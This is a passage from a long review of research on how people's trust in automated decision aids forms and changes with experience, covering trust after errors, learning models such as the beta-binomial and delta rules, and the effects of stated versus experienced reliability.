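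It is fairer to compare only vials that the pharmacist should have accepted and the AI wrongly rejected. For these vials, trust fell by 18.1 points when the AI interrupted the pharmacist and by 16.0 when its prediction was visible from the start. It fell by 10.8 when the pharmacist had made the same mistake as the AI and so received nothing from it until the feedback. That last figure comes from fewer than 30 cases, but it is consistent with the picture-recognition experiment, where the aid's errors seemed to reduce trust slightly more if the participant had been right without it. This suggests that people judge a system partly against what they could have done themselves.

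### Different people behind one curve

A group's average trust curve may not match that of anyone in the group. If an error lowers trust by 30 points in half of a group and has no effect on the other half, the average loss is 15 points, which nobody experienced. The pharmacists' reactions varied at least this much, with an average change after an error of 15.80 and a standard deviation of 23.60. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, final trust also varied more among people who used the less reliable aid. Its standard deviation was almost 26 points in the group with the 70% reliable aid and 15 in the group with the 90% reliable one.

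Some of this variation follows a pattern. In the online study reported in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, people watched a recording from a simulated self-driving car as it approached ten intersections. They pressed a key if they wanted to take over and rated their trust after each intersection. The car started to brake smoothly more than 60 metres before the line at good intersections, but braked hard within the last 25 metres at bad ones. The analysis included 138 people whose drives had a bad intersection early enough to show what happened afterwards.

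For each person, the researchers calculated 12 features of the trust curve, such as its starting level and how fast it fell after bad braking, and used an algorithm to sort the curves into two groups. The 102 "confident" people began with higher trust than the 36 "skeptical" people, lost it more slowly, and trusted the car more during the recovery. Some people's trust stayed low throughout, however well the car drove.

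Separate models for the two groups predicted trust better than one model for everybody, reducing the error by 31%. Splitting people by age reduced it by only 5%, and splitting them by gender didn't help. The 31% reduction is more informative than the groups' differences on all 12 features, because the algorithm had used those features to form the groups. However, the researchers used each person's whole drive to decide which group they belonged to. A real car would have to classify its driver from the first few minutes, and would sometimes get it wrong.

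Yang's research group at the University of Michigan has found three types of people instead of two. "Bayesian decision makers" revise their trust steadily and predictably as evidence comes in, "oscillators" have trust that swings widely, and "disbelievers" keep their trust low largely regardless of what happens. Disbelievers were the least likely to follow an automated threat detector blindly. Personal characteristics predicted a person's type with 70% accuracy.

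The number of types probably depends on the method, since an algorithm can divide a smooth range of people into however many groups researchers choose. But both projects found people whose trust starts low and stays low. For them, initial trust predicts later trust well, and the steadily rising average curve is misleading. People who trust a system less at first may also react most strongly when it fails.

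### Does early experience count for more?

In the self-driving study, the first bad intersection lowered trust much more than the second, and trust recovered more slowly afterwards than it had grown before. This might mean that early events matter more, but trust was also at its highest just before the first bad intersection, so it had the most room to fall. To test the effect of order, researchers have to show people the same successes and failures in different orders.

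Several experiments from Dalhousie University in Canada come close to this. Participants decide whether an image contains more blue or more orange squares, which is difficult because the ratio is 51 to 49, and an automated aid recommends an answer. There are six blocks of 50 trials. For one group the aid improves from 50% to 100% reliability in steps of 10 points, and for the other it declines from 100% to 50%. The aid is therefore right in 75% of all trials for both groups. The table shows the aid's reliability in each block and its average reliability up to that point.

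| Block | Improving aid: this block | Improving aid: so far | Declining aid: this block | Declining aid: so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 55% | 90% | 95% |
| 3 | 70% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 65% | 70% | 85% |
| 5 | 90% | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| 6 | 100% | 75% | 50% | 75% |

If people base their trust mainly on recent trials, as in Lee and Moray's equation, trust in the two aids should cross around the middle of the session. If they weight every trial equally, trust in the declining aid should stay higher until the end, when the two levels meet. Higher trust in the declining aid at the end would mean that people give early trials more weight than later ones.

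Results on how trust changes during use don't agree. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) followed up an experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues in which trust fell in both groups, even as one of the aids became perfect. In the follow-up, 80 people gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Trust stayed about the same throughout, with no difference between the groups.

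Participants in both experiments received no feedback on whether they or the aid had been right, which probably explains much of the results. Suppose that a participant judges the colours correctly 65% of the time. An aid that is right half the time will agree with her in 50% of trials, and a perfect aid will agree with her in 65%. Without feedback, she has to judge the aid almost entirely by how often it agrees with her, so a perfect aid seems wrong about a third of the time, and an improvement from 50% to 100% accuracy looks small.

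Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, therefore repeated the experiment with another 80 people and showed them the correct answer after every trial. Contrary to their expectation, trust did not follow reliability. People who began with the perfect aid trusted it more than the other group trusted theirs, and trust did not change significantly from block to block in either group. By the last block, the more trusted aid was no better than chance, while the less trusted aid was always correct.

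This is the clearest evidence that early experience can outweigh later experience, but it has two problems. First, comparing two groups with 80 people in total should give a test with 78 degrees of freedom, but Holland and Neyedli report 452. Their test seems to treat repeated ratings from the same person as if they came from different people, which makes a difference between groups look more certain than it is. Second, participants first rated their trust only after ten trials with the aid, so it is hard to rule out that one group happened to be more trusting from the start.

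Flat ratings may also reflect habit. Someone who has to move the same slider 30 times may put it roughly where it was last time unless something dramatic has happened, so the ratings might make trust look more stable than it is.

### What people did with the advice

People's behaviour was less stable than their ratings. Holland and colleagues measured how often people switched to the aid's answer when it disagreed with their own. Switching tended to increase in the group whose aid improved and decrease in the group whose aid declined. Each trend was weak by itself, but the difference between them was clear. The accuracy of people's final answers also rose and fell with the aid's reliability, as it did in the version with feedback.

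Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change independently of trust. People may have noticed the change in the aid and acted on it without reporting it, but they could also have behaved this way without noticing anything. A perfect aid disagrees with people only when they are wrong, which is mostly on images where they were guessing and are happy to switch. An aid that is right half the time also disagrees with them on many images that they saw clearly. People who switch when they feel unsure will therefore follow a good aid more often than a bad one, even if their opinion of it never changes. People's accuracy is even weaker evidence that they noticed the change, since anyone who follows an aid at a constant rate will be more accurate when the aid is more accurate.

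### When a good start becomes a new prior

A prior is a person's belief about a system's reliability before using it, together with how firmly they hold that belief. A long first phase of use can act as a prior for later use. After 50 perfect trials, a person has a high estimate of the aid's reliability and good reason to be confident in that estimate, so errors in the next phase may look like bad luck. In this sense, the dynamic learned trust from the first phase becomes the initial trust for the second.

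Adding up evidence produces part of this effect. If someone keeps a running average, the tenth trial moves it a tenth of the distance to the new outcome, and the hundredth only a hundredth, so trust settles, as the pharmacists' did. But a running average can't explain the lasting gap between the two groups in the colour task, because it gives early and late trials the same weight in the end, and the groups would have met at 75%.

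People may judge a system's reliability too soon. In a virtual-reality experiment with a simulated robot, *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) found that participants judged the robot's reliability before they had accumulated enough evidence. Early results can be misleading. An aid that is right 70% of the time will get at least nine of its first ten answers right about 15% of the time. Concluding from those answers that the aid is right 90% of the time is an understandable mistake, but it does harm later if the person doesn't revise the estimate as they see more answers.

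Holland and Neyedli suggest another mechanism, in which people who start with a reliable aid become less critical and stop monitoring its performance. Lee's dissertation offers some support, since his operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. This mechanism would make good first impressions last longer than bad ones, because trusting people would miss later errors while suspicious people would be watching when the system improved. The colour task does not test this idea well, however, because participants in the 2025 version saw the right answer after every trial, whether or not they were paying attention to the aid. In that version, low trust in the improving aid lasted just as long as high trust in the declining one.

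Outside the laboratory, bad first impressions can also last because people stop using the system. The participants in these experiments had to look at every recommendation, but a commuter who gives up on her car's lane-keeping after a bad first week will never see that it works well in the second.

How poorly an aid performs at first may also affect how trust changes. Rittenberg and colleagues found that trust fell even as the aid improved from 50% to 100%, then ran another group whose aid started at 70%. Trust in this aid rose for the first four blocks, until the aid was perfect, and then levelled off. In the first block, however, people trusted the 70% aid less than the other group had trusted the 50% aid. This counts against the idea that people dismiss an aid that starts at chance but stay open-minded about one that is of some use. A bad first impression can't have held the 50% group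 back if theirs was the better of the two.

### Early failures and sudden failures

Other researchers have varied when the errors occur. Sanchez and colleagues found that the distribution of errors still influenced people's behaviour after the system's reliability had changed, which suggests that a period of poor reliability has a lasting effect. Munjal Desai and colleagues had people drive a robot that could also steer itself, and made its autonomous mode unreliable at different points in the run. They measured trust both during and after the run. Early drops in reliability lowered trust at the time, but much of this loss did not show in the ratings taken at the end.

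The robot study shows that an experiment with a single questionnaire at the end could easily miss an early failure that mattered a lot during use. The study also fits poorly with the idea that the first phase sets trust permanently, since lasting distrust should have shown up in the final ratings. Either people's trust had recovered by then, as it did in the pasteurisation plant and in Kraus and colleagues' driving simulator, or the better performance at the end affected how they remembered the whole run.

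The experiments in which trust recovers differ from those in which it hardly moves in how easily people could notice the change in the system. It is hard to miss a pump that suddenly stops obeying its setting or a robot that begins to steer badly. In the colour task, the aid's reliability changed by only 10 percentage points at a time. In a block of 50 trials, that meant 40 correct answers instead of 45, which few people would notice without counting. Early experience may therefore dominate mainly when later changes are gradual, while a sudden failure would affect almost anyone's trust. The colour task does not settle this, because after six blocks the total change was as large as it could be, yet people who had seen every correct answer still rated the aid much as they had at the start.

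## How quickly should experience outweigh prior information, and how do people actually learn?

The claim that people in the colour task learned too slowly requires a standard for how fast they should have learned. There is a simple statistical standard for a system whose reliability stays the same, and it can be adapted to systems whose reliability changes.

### Prior information as imagined trials

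The beta-binomial model treats what a person knows beforehand as if it were a number of trials they had already seen. Suppose that the maker of an inspection aid says it is 90% reliable, but it is really right 75% of the time. A buyer who gives this claim the weight of 20 trials starts as if she had already watched the aid get 18 cases right and two wrong. She then adds each real case to the count. If k is the number of imagined trials and n the number of real ones,

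estimate = (k × prior estimate + number of real cases the aid got right) / (k + n).

After n real trials, the prior has a weight of k/(k + n) and experience has the rest, where k is the number of trials the prior is treated as being worth. Suppose a system's claimed success rate is 90% and its true rate is 75%. If a buyer gives the claim the weight of 20 trials, the claim and her experience count equally after 20 real trials, and her estimate will average 82.5%. After 100 trials, it will average 77.5%. If she had given the claim the weight of only five trials, her estimate would already average 78% after 20.

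The right k depends on how far such claims can be trusted. Suppose that aids advertised as 90% reliable do average 90%, but their individual reliabilities have a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. The claim is then worth about 20 trials. If the standard deviation is 12 points, it is worth about five. A published test on 500 cases may also be worth far fewer than 500 trials to someone whose cases differ from those tested, such as a road inspector who works in fog.

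Giving the claim some weight makes the buyer's estimate more accurate when the claim is true. If the aid really is 90% reliable, a buyer who ignores the claim and counts only her first 20 cases will typically be off by 6.7 points. With k = 20, the typical error is half that. But if the claim is false, giving it weight means she corrects her estimate more slowly.

### A constant learning rate

Psychologists more often describe learning with the delta rule, in which a person corrects their estimate by a fixed fraction of each surprise:

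new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate).

The outcome is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong. Each trial multiplies the weight of all earlier information by (1 − learning rate), so the starting estimate keeps a weight of (1 − learning rate)^n after n trials. The starting estimate loses half its weight after about 14 trials at a learning rate of 0.05, and after about three at 0.2. The table applies both rules to the aid that is supposed to be 90% reliable but is really 75%.

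| Learner | Weight of prior after 20 trials | Average estimate after 20 | Weight of prior after 100 trials | Average estimate after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts trials, k = 20 | 50% | 82.5% | 17% | 77.5% |
| Counts trials, k = 5 | 20% | 78.0% | 5% | 75.7% |
| Delta rule, rate 0.05 | 36% | 80.4% | 0.6% | 75.1% |
| Delta rule, rate 0.2 | 1% | 75.2% | almost 0% | 75.0% |

The fastest learner looks best in the table only because the table shows averages. At a rate of 0.2, one failure lowers an estimate of 75% by 15 points, and the estimate keeps varying around the true value indefinitely, with a standard deviation of about 14 points, compared with 7 points at a rate of 0.05. For the person who counts trials with k = 20, the standard deviation is less than 4 points after 100 trials.

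Counting trials amounts to using a delta rule with a learning rate of 1/(k + n), which falls as experience grows. With k = 20, the rate is 0.048 on the first trial and 0.008 on the hundredth. A falling rate is ideal if the system never changes, but it makes people adjust too slowly if it does. Suppose that someone with k = 20 has watched an aid work at 90% for 180 trials when a dirty camera lowers its reliability to 60%. Twenty trials later, her estimate is still about 87%. A delta-rule learner who started from 90% would estimate 71% with a rate of 0.05, and 60% with a rate of 0.2. People should therefore learn faster about less stable systems, but a new user usually doesn't know how stable a system is.

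### Why rare failures slow learning

Even an ideal learner needs a lot of experience with a good system to judge its reliability. To tell whether an aid is 75% or 90% reliable, the learner can compare how likely the observed results are at each level. A failure is 2.5 times as likely from the 75% aid, and a success is 0.83 times as likely. If the aid really is 75% reliable, it takes about 32 trials on average, typically including eight failures, for the evidence to favor 75% by 20 to 1. The true average is slightly higher because the evidence changes in steps and overshoots that threshold.

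A prior shifts the starting point. Someone who begins by thinking 90% is 20 times as likely as 75% needs about 32 trials to consider them equally likely, and about 32 more to think 75% is 20 times as likely as 90%.

Telling 99% from 99.9% reliability takes over 200 trials when 99% is true. A failure is ten times as likely from the worse system, so two failures are nearly enough to tell them apart, but seeing that many takes 200 trials on average. If there are no failures, it takes 331 trials to favour 99.9% by 20 to 1. For the commuter, who makes two trips each working day, that is about eight months. For most of that time, she would have little besides prior information to tell the two cars apart, even though one would fail ten times as often as the other.

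Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, studied how people cope when a system gets worse without warning. They reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people checked smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. Participants first learned the aid's reliability, either 75% or 90%, over at least 60 training trials. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points, and participants pressed a button if they thought it had declined.

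By the end, it took an estimated drop of 4.6 points from the 90% baseline to give an even chance of a report, but only 2.5 points from the 75% baseline. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good record makes people dismiss early errors as bad luck. Their fitted model gives these chances that a typical participant would have reported a decline within the 100 trials:

| Actual drop | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
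|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

Much of the difference comes from the first row. People with the 75% aid often reported a decline that hadn't happened, which also makes them look quick to spot small declines. People with the 90% aid were better at telling a real drop from none, as expected, since a fall from 90% to 85% provides nearly twice as much evidence per trial as a fall from 75% to 70%. The experiment shows that a good record makes people more reluctant to report a decline, but it doesn't show that they learn less from each error. Learning slows when failures are rare, and at 90% reliability they are not yet very rare.

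All these calculations assume that people notice every failure. Suppose that a user of the 75% aid notices only two of every five errors and counts the rest as successes. The aid will seem to be right 90% of the time, and no amount of experience will correct the maker's claim. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) evaluates people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability as their exposure to the aid and the salience of its errors vary. It considers sensitivity as well as calibration, since estimates can rise and fall with the system's reliability and still be too low throughout.

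### Classifying ships

The most detailed record of how people's estimates of automation reliability change comes from a simulated maritime task in which students at the University of Western Australia identified vessels on a display. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reports two of the experiments, and Hutchinson and colleagues published another the same year. For each vessel, students used a set of rules to choose one of six categories, rated their confidence, saw the automation's recommendation, and accepted or rejected it. They then learned the right answer and estimated the probability that the automation's next classification would be correct. Most earlier studies had asked for estimates only after a block of cases.

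The automation's reliability changed without warning. In one experiment, it was 90% or 60% for the first 40 vessels, depending on the group, and 75% for the remaining 80. In another, it switched between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels, starting high for one group and low for a second, while a third group had 75% throughout. In the last experiment, it began at 90%, dropped to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 vessels, and returned to 90% for the final 80.

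On average, the students' estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it and never quite reached it, so they were sensitive but poorly calibrated. Hutchinson and colleagues also found that after a period of low reliability, students gave lower estimates even when the automation was working well again.

At the same time, the latest outcome had a large effect on the next estimate, which psychologists call a recency effect. No real pattern justified this reaction, because the automation got a fixed number right in each set of eight or ten vessels. If it was going to get eight out of ten right, for example, it would get seven of the other nine right (78%) after a correct first answer and eight of the other nine (89%) after a wrong one. A success should therefore have lowered expectations slightly, if anything. Nobody could be expected to work this out, but the students' strong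 reaction to the last case made their estimates less accurate within each set.

The students' behaviour only partly followed their estimates of the automation's reliability. They accepted its advice more when they rated its ability above their own, but after a period of low reliability, acceptance and perceived reliability diverged. A learning rule could therefore describe people's estimates perfectly and still predict their behaviour poorly.

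### Which rule fits best?

A 2024 reanalysis of all three experiments compared seven models of how the students might have learned. It covered 240 people in eight groups, after excluding 20 who seemed not to be taking the estimates seriously. Two of the models were the beta-binomial model and the delta rule described above. In three others, people draw on memories of particular cases. In the sixth, from research by Gallistel and colleagues, people keep an estimate until the evidence suggests it is wrong, then change it in one step. The seventh was a baseline in which people never learn.

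The seventh model, a "two-kernel" delta rule, fitted best in seven of the eight groups after a penalty for its extra parameters. It also fitted best in the eighth once the researchers removed one student who had answered unusually. In this model, a person keeps a slow and a fast running estimate of reliability and normally reports the slow one. If the two differ by more than a threshold, a sign that the system may have changed, the person reports the fast one.

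The table gives the average fitted values for each group.

| Reliability of the automation | Starting estimate | Slow rate | Fast rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, then 75% | 78% | 0.03 | 0.35 | 31 points |
| 60%, then 75% | 58% | 0.03 | 0.38 | 35 points |
| Switching, 95% first | 74% | 0.03 | 0.35 | 30 points |
| Switching, 55% first | 67% | 0.01 | 0.44 | 34 points |
| 75% throughout | 69% | 0.01 | 0.44 | 31 points |
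| 90%, drop to 30%, 90% | 84% | 0.04 | 0.31 | 29 points |
| 90%, drop to 50%, 90% | 80% | 0.02 | 0.11 | 15 points |
| 90%, drop to 70%, 90% | 77% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 33 points |

A student with the values in the first row starts at 78%. If the automation gets its first vessel wrong, the slow estimate falls to 76% and the fast one to 51%. The gap is below the threshold, so the student reports 76%. After a second error, the estimates are 73% and 33%. The gap now exceeds the threshold, so the report drops to 33%. One correct answer then raises the fast estimate to 56%, which brings the gap back below the threshold, and the report returns to 74%. Real people's reports are unlikely to swing this sharply, and the averages mix students with different values. But the example shows how one person can overreact to recent events and still be slow to change their underlying opinion. The ordinary delta rule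 has a single learning rate, so it can't capture both, and in these data it underestimated the effect of the last outcome.

Prior beliefs last much longer under the slow estimate than under the fast one. At a slow learning rate of 0.03, they lose half their weight after 23 vessels. At 0.01, this takes 69 vessels, and a fifth of the weight remains after all 160. At the fast rates in most of the groups, they lose half their weight within two vessels. In Lee and Moray's equation for trust in the pasteurisation plant, past influences shrink by 43% per trial. This is equivalent to a learning rate of 0.43, which is similar to the fast estimate. Lee later found that operators had lasting individual biases, which may reflect something more like the slow estimate.

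### Why the Bayesian benchmark fitted badly

The beta-binomial model best described only 0% to 9% of the students in each group whom the researchers could classify clearly. This is unsurprising in most groups, because the model assumes constant reliability and the automation's reliability changed. But it also did badly in the group where reliability stayed at 75%, scoring worse than the model in which nobody learns. The beta-binomial model gives every past case the same weight, so it can't produce a large recency effect.

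This is weaker evidence of irrationality than it may seem. No one told the students in that group that the automation would stay the same, so it was reasonable for them to give recent cases more weight, as a Bayesian who thinks a system might change would. The results rule out one set of assumptions for most people, but not Bayesian learning in general.

The way the researchers asked for estimates may also have mattered. The slider went back to 50% before each answer, so students had to choose a new value every time. In the experiments by Gallistel and colleagues, it stayed at the previous answer, which makes it easier to leave an estimate alone and so may favour a model in which estimates change in occasional steps. However, the reset could pull answers towards 50%. Asking about the next classification, rather than reliability in general, might also encourage people to think in terms of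 streaks.

Students also differed a lot in which model described them best. The researchers could clearly assign 83% of them to one model. Among these students, the two-kernel rule best described 17% to 48% of each group, the simple delta rule 5% to 22%, and the step model 4% to 37%. Each group had only about 25 classified students, so each student accounts for about 4 percentage points and the exact shares are unreliable.

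Some students were best described as not learning at all: 4% of the group with the largest temporary drop in reliability and 47% of the group with the smallest. (The paper's summary gives the range as 7% to 47%, but its breakdown by group includes the 4%.) Some of them may not have been paying attention. But the researchers had told students in the group with the smallest drop that the automation was historically 90% reliable, and it was that reliable for 120 of the 160 vessels. A student who believed this and never changed their estimate would have been right most of the time.

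These learning rates make the colour task harder to explain. Even at the slowest rate in the table, 0.01, a person would have finished that task with an estimate of about 87% for the aid that improved to 100%, and 63% for the one that declined to 50%. Yet Holland and Neyedli found higher trust in the declining aid. This may be partly because the students in Western Australia predicted whether the automation would be right next time, while people in the colour task rated their trust. A person could notice that an aid has become more accurate and still not feel able to trust it. Testing this explanation would require an experiment that asks the same people both questions.

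### Learning from remembered cases

*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) offers another account, one without a running estimate. In this model, people store each experience as a memory of the situation, their choice and the outcome. When they next decide whether to use the automation, they blend the outcomes of similar experiences into an expectation. Nothing in the model is specific to trust, because the same memory processes would apply to any other decision.

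Lebiere and colleagues based the model on a search task in which people had to find a red circle in an aerial image. They could get help at once from an automated assistant that pointed to the right place 70% of the time, or wait five seconds for a human commander who was always right. The model reproduced people's choices between the two fairly well. After a series of decisions, the model's blended expectation was also similar to people's ratings of the automation's reliability.

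A memory's strength depends on how often and how recently a person had the experience. It fades with time t as t^(−d), where a larger d means faster forgetting. If d is 0.5, a common choice in such models, the memory of a case from 25 trials ago is a fifth as strong as the memory of the last case, and one from 100 trials ago is a tenth as strong. Under a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.2, the case from 25 trials ago would have less than 1% of the last case's weight. A single forgetting process can therefore produce both a strong recency effect and a long memory for bad periods, which the two-kernel rule can explain only with two learning rates.

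The 2024 comparison found that memory-based models mostly did worse than the two-kernel rule, but none of those it tested blended many fading memories, as this one does. Two assumed that people base each estimate on a single remembered case or a simple average, and the third assumed that they look for earlier sequences that match the last few outcomes. If people do blend fading memories, prior information would presumably act as extra memories, perhaps of a friend's story or a similar product, which is close to the idea of imagined trials.

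### Learning when an AI is right

So far, learning has meant estimating one number, but a user can also learn which of a system's answers to believe. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people. Participants watched coloured dots for a second, saw an AI's answer about which colour was more common and its reported confidence, then judged whether the AI was right and got immediate feedback. The colours were in fact equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only useful information.

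The AI was right half the time in all four groups. Its confidence was roughly accurate in the first group, too high in the second and too low in the third. In the fourth it was reversed, so the AI was more likely to be right when it was less confident. Over 50 trials, the share of correct judgements rose from 55–62% to 86–88% in the first three groups and from 42% to 69% in the fourth. A perfect learner could have reached 97% in any of the four groups.

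Li and Steyvers fitted a delta rule to both people's general trust in the AI and their belief about how well its confidence predicts its accuracy. They estimated that people initially expected an AI with 50% confidence to be right about 65% of the time, and expected accuracy to rise with confidence. General trust fell sharply in the group with the overconfident AI and rose sharply in the group with the underconfident one. In the group with the underconfident AI, correct answers changed general trust much more than errors did, so failures don't always have the stronger effect.

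The belief that the AI's confidence is a good sign was harder to reverse. In the fourth group, 44% of people were still right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The true share who failed to learn may be slightly higher, since someone who guessed would score above 60% about 13% of the time. In the model, the people who failed to learn had given up their original belief by the end of the 50 trials and ignored the AI's confidence, while the successful learners treated high confidence as a warning.

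This suggests that how long prior information lasts depends on what it is about. If people are wrong about how often a system succeeds, they only need to adjust their estimate, and every outcome helps them do so. But if they are wrong about how to read the system's signals, they may need to think of a different rule before they can learn much from the outcomes.

### What the students knew beforehand

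The main weakness of the maritime experiments for comparing initial and dynamic trust is that most students had heard nothing about the automation's reliability. Their starting estimates were general assumptions about an unfamiliar aid, closer to dispositional trust than to trust based on a reputation or test result.

The fitted starting values are also an imperfect measure of those assumptions. In the experiment where the automation began at 90% for one group and 60% for the other, both groups had the same information before the first vessel. Their average fitted starting values should therefore have been about equal, but they were 78% and 58%. Students gave their first estimate only after seeing one outcome, and they may have learned faster from the first few vessels than a slow rate of 0.03 allows. The fitting procedure would then have counted some of this early learning as part of the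 prior. If so, the students' priors were weak and experience quickly outweighed them, as one would expect from people who knew nothing about the automation.

The delta rule also doesn't represent how firmly someone holds a belief. The influence of a starting estimate of 90% fades at the same rate whether the estimate comes from a guess or from a test on thousands of cases. The beta-binomial model captures this difference with k, but estimating k requires giving people prior information of different quality and observing how long its influence lasts.

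The students in the final experiment did have a historical figure, 90%, and their starting estimates averaged between 77% and 84%, compared with between 58% and 78% in the other two experiments. The figure may have raised expectations, but the automation's good early performance could have done the same. The figure was also correct for the first 40 vessels, so students who believed it completely and students who ignored it and counted successes would both have ended up near 90%.

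## What happens when stated and experienced reliability disagree?

If experience overrides prior information, a false claim about a system's reliability should eventually stop mattering. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, tested this with an automated aid that was right 75% of the time. Participants used it while doing two tasks at once. Some were told beforehand that the aid was 90% reliable, some 75%, and some 60%. One experiment lasted two days and another four.

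Before they used the aid, each group's expectations matched the reliability figure it had received. After the first day, the 90% group's perceptions no longer differed from the aid's true reliability, but the 60% group underestimated the aid's reliability throughout both experiments. Even so, the groups used the aid to a similar extent, and their use generally stayed level or increased with experience.

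Experience therefore corrected for the overstated figure but not the understated one, though both were 15 points from the truth. The size of this asymmetry is uncertain because the test may have missed a small difference, so the 90% group might still have rated the aid a few points too high. But the same pattern appeared in both experiments, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

### Why the low figure lasted longer

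Even an ideal learner would show some asymmetry. A 75% reliable aid soon fails more often than a claim of 90% implies, whereas a claim of 60% is harder to refute. As calculated earlier, it takes about 32 trials on average for the evidence to favour 75% over 90% by 20 to 1. The same calculation gives about 60 trials for 75% over 60%. People who work with an aid for four days presumably see far more than 60 cases, so this difference could explain a delay but not an error that lasts until the end.

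People may also give failures too much weight. Suppose they count each failure as 1.3 failures, so that a 75% reliable aid seems to be right about 70% of the time, and the stated figure still makes up a quarter of their estimate. The 90% group will then arrive at 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 70 = 75%, which is right, and the 60% group at 67.5%, which is too low. In this example, the 90% group hasn't learned any better than the 60% group. Both groups overweight failures and rely too much on the stated figure, but in the 90% group the two errors cancel out.

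*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* gives some support to the assumption behind this example. It reports that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids, and suggests that the perfect automation schema may be the reason. People with this schema expect automation to work almost without error, so any error counts heavily against it. But the schema fits the 90% group better than the 60% group. People who have heard that an aid is wrong 40% of the time should hardly be shocked when it makes a mistake, and its successes should surprise them more. If they also gave failures too much weight, a more likely reason is that failures are easier to notice, because they interrupt someone who is busy with another task.

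If this explanation is right, people who heard the true figure should also end up with estimates that are slightly too low, at about 71% in the example. As the stated figure loses its influence, every group's estimate should drift towards 70%, so in a longer experiment even the 90% group should underestimate the aid's reliability.

Confirmation bias might also contribute. Someone who has heard "60%" may take each error as proof of the claim and dismiss a run of successes as luck. But this bias alone would make high figures persist as much as low ones. Slow learning also helps explain why stated figures persist, but not why low ones persist longer. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy moved in the right direction but at only about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes.

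People who distrust a system may use it less and so see less evidence that it works, like the commuter who gives up on her car's lane-keeping. This doesn't explain the experiment well, because the groups used the aid about equally. The 90% group's high estimate also came down within a day, which is hard to explain if trusting people stop monitoring, as Holland and Neyedli suggested for the colour task.

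### Why people used the aid about equally

People who thought less of the aid may have used it just as much because the decision also depends on how well they would do without it. Suppose a participant busy with a second task would be right only 60% of the time without help. She should use the aid whether she thinks it is 68% or 75% reliable. The stated figure would affect her decision only if it moved her estimate of the aid's reliability across 60%.

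Similar use of the aid was not necessarily sensible. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research by Wickens and Dixon which found that an aid less than about 70–75% reliable may be worse than no aid. Anyone who believed the 60% figure therefore had a good reason to ignore the aid. However, people often rely on a poor aid because it frees their attention for other work.

People may also be slow to adjust how much they use an aid, whatever they think of it. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 people did a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. The aid's reliability and the task's difficulty varied between participants. Their results with the aid were always worse than the best strategy would have achieved, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable or the task was hardest. People did not increase their dependence enough when the aid was better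 or when they needed it more. If real differences in quality affect use too little, a false claim about quality may affect it very little.

An earlier project did find an effect on use. In *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009) gave people subtly different descriptions of an automated alerting system before they used it while receiving packages and dispatching trucks in a simulated warehouse. The descriptions changed what people expected and how much they depended on the system. This effect persisted after people had seen some of the system's successes and failures, but it apparently disappeared with more experience. People then based their dependence on how often the alarms were wrong. Older adults depended on the system more than younger adults but otherwise behaved similarly.

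The two sets of results are compatible if descriptions affect use only early on. Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave people days of practice, and most of that effect could have faded by then. Beliefs seem to take longer to change than use does, at least when the description was too pessimistic. One reason may be that people immediately notice the consequences of using an aid, such as wasted effort after a false alarm, while a wrong belief about a percentage has no consequences for them.

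### Being told and finding out

Decision researchers have studied a similar contrast using gambles, such as one that usually pays a little but loses a lot one time in 20. People who read these odds tend to act as if the loss were more likely than it is, while people who learn the odds by playing tend to act as if it were less likely. Researchers call this difference the description-experience gap. It arises partly because small samples often contain no rare events. Someone who plays ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing the loss. Similarly, a driver who reads that a car's steering system fails on one trip in 100 may worry more than a driver who has made 50 trips in the car, since there is a 60% chance that the system worked on all 50.

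*The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Mishler and colleagues, 2018) looked for a similar gap in trust. In two experiments, people used a detection system to help them spot phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages that pose as trustworthy ones. The researchers varied the system's reliability, the difficulty of the task, whether people received a description of the system's reliability, and whether they got feedback.

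Feedback improved the calibration of both what people said about the system and what they did, while the description raised only their reported trust. This resembles Barg-Walkow and Rogers's result, in which stated figures changed people's perceptions of the aid more than their use of it. It also extends the gap between the effects of description and experience from rare events to common ones. Even a small sample will usually contain some common errors, so the gap must have another cause besides small samples that miss rare events.

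I think the most likely cause is that feedback gives people more than an estimate of the system's reliability. It also shows them how good they are at the task, and it may teach them to recognize phishing emails. People who know only that a system is 80% reliable can't tell whether to follow it when they disagree with it, because they don't know how reliable they are themselves. The experiments therefore show that feedback is more useful than a description, but not that people disregard descriptions. They also don't show which source people believe when the two conflict, because the description wasn't false.

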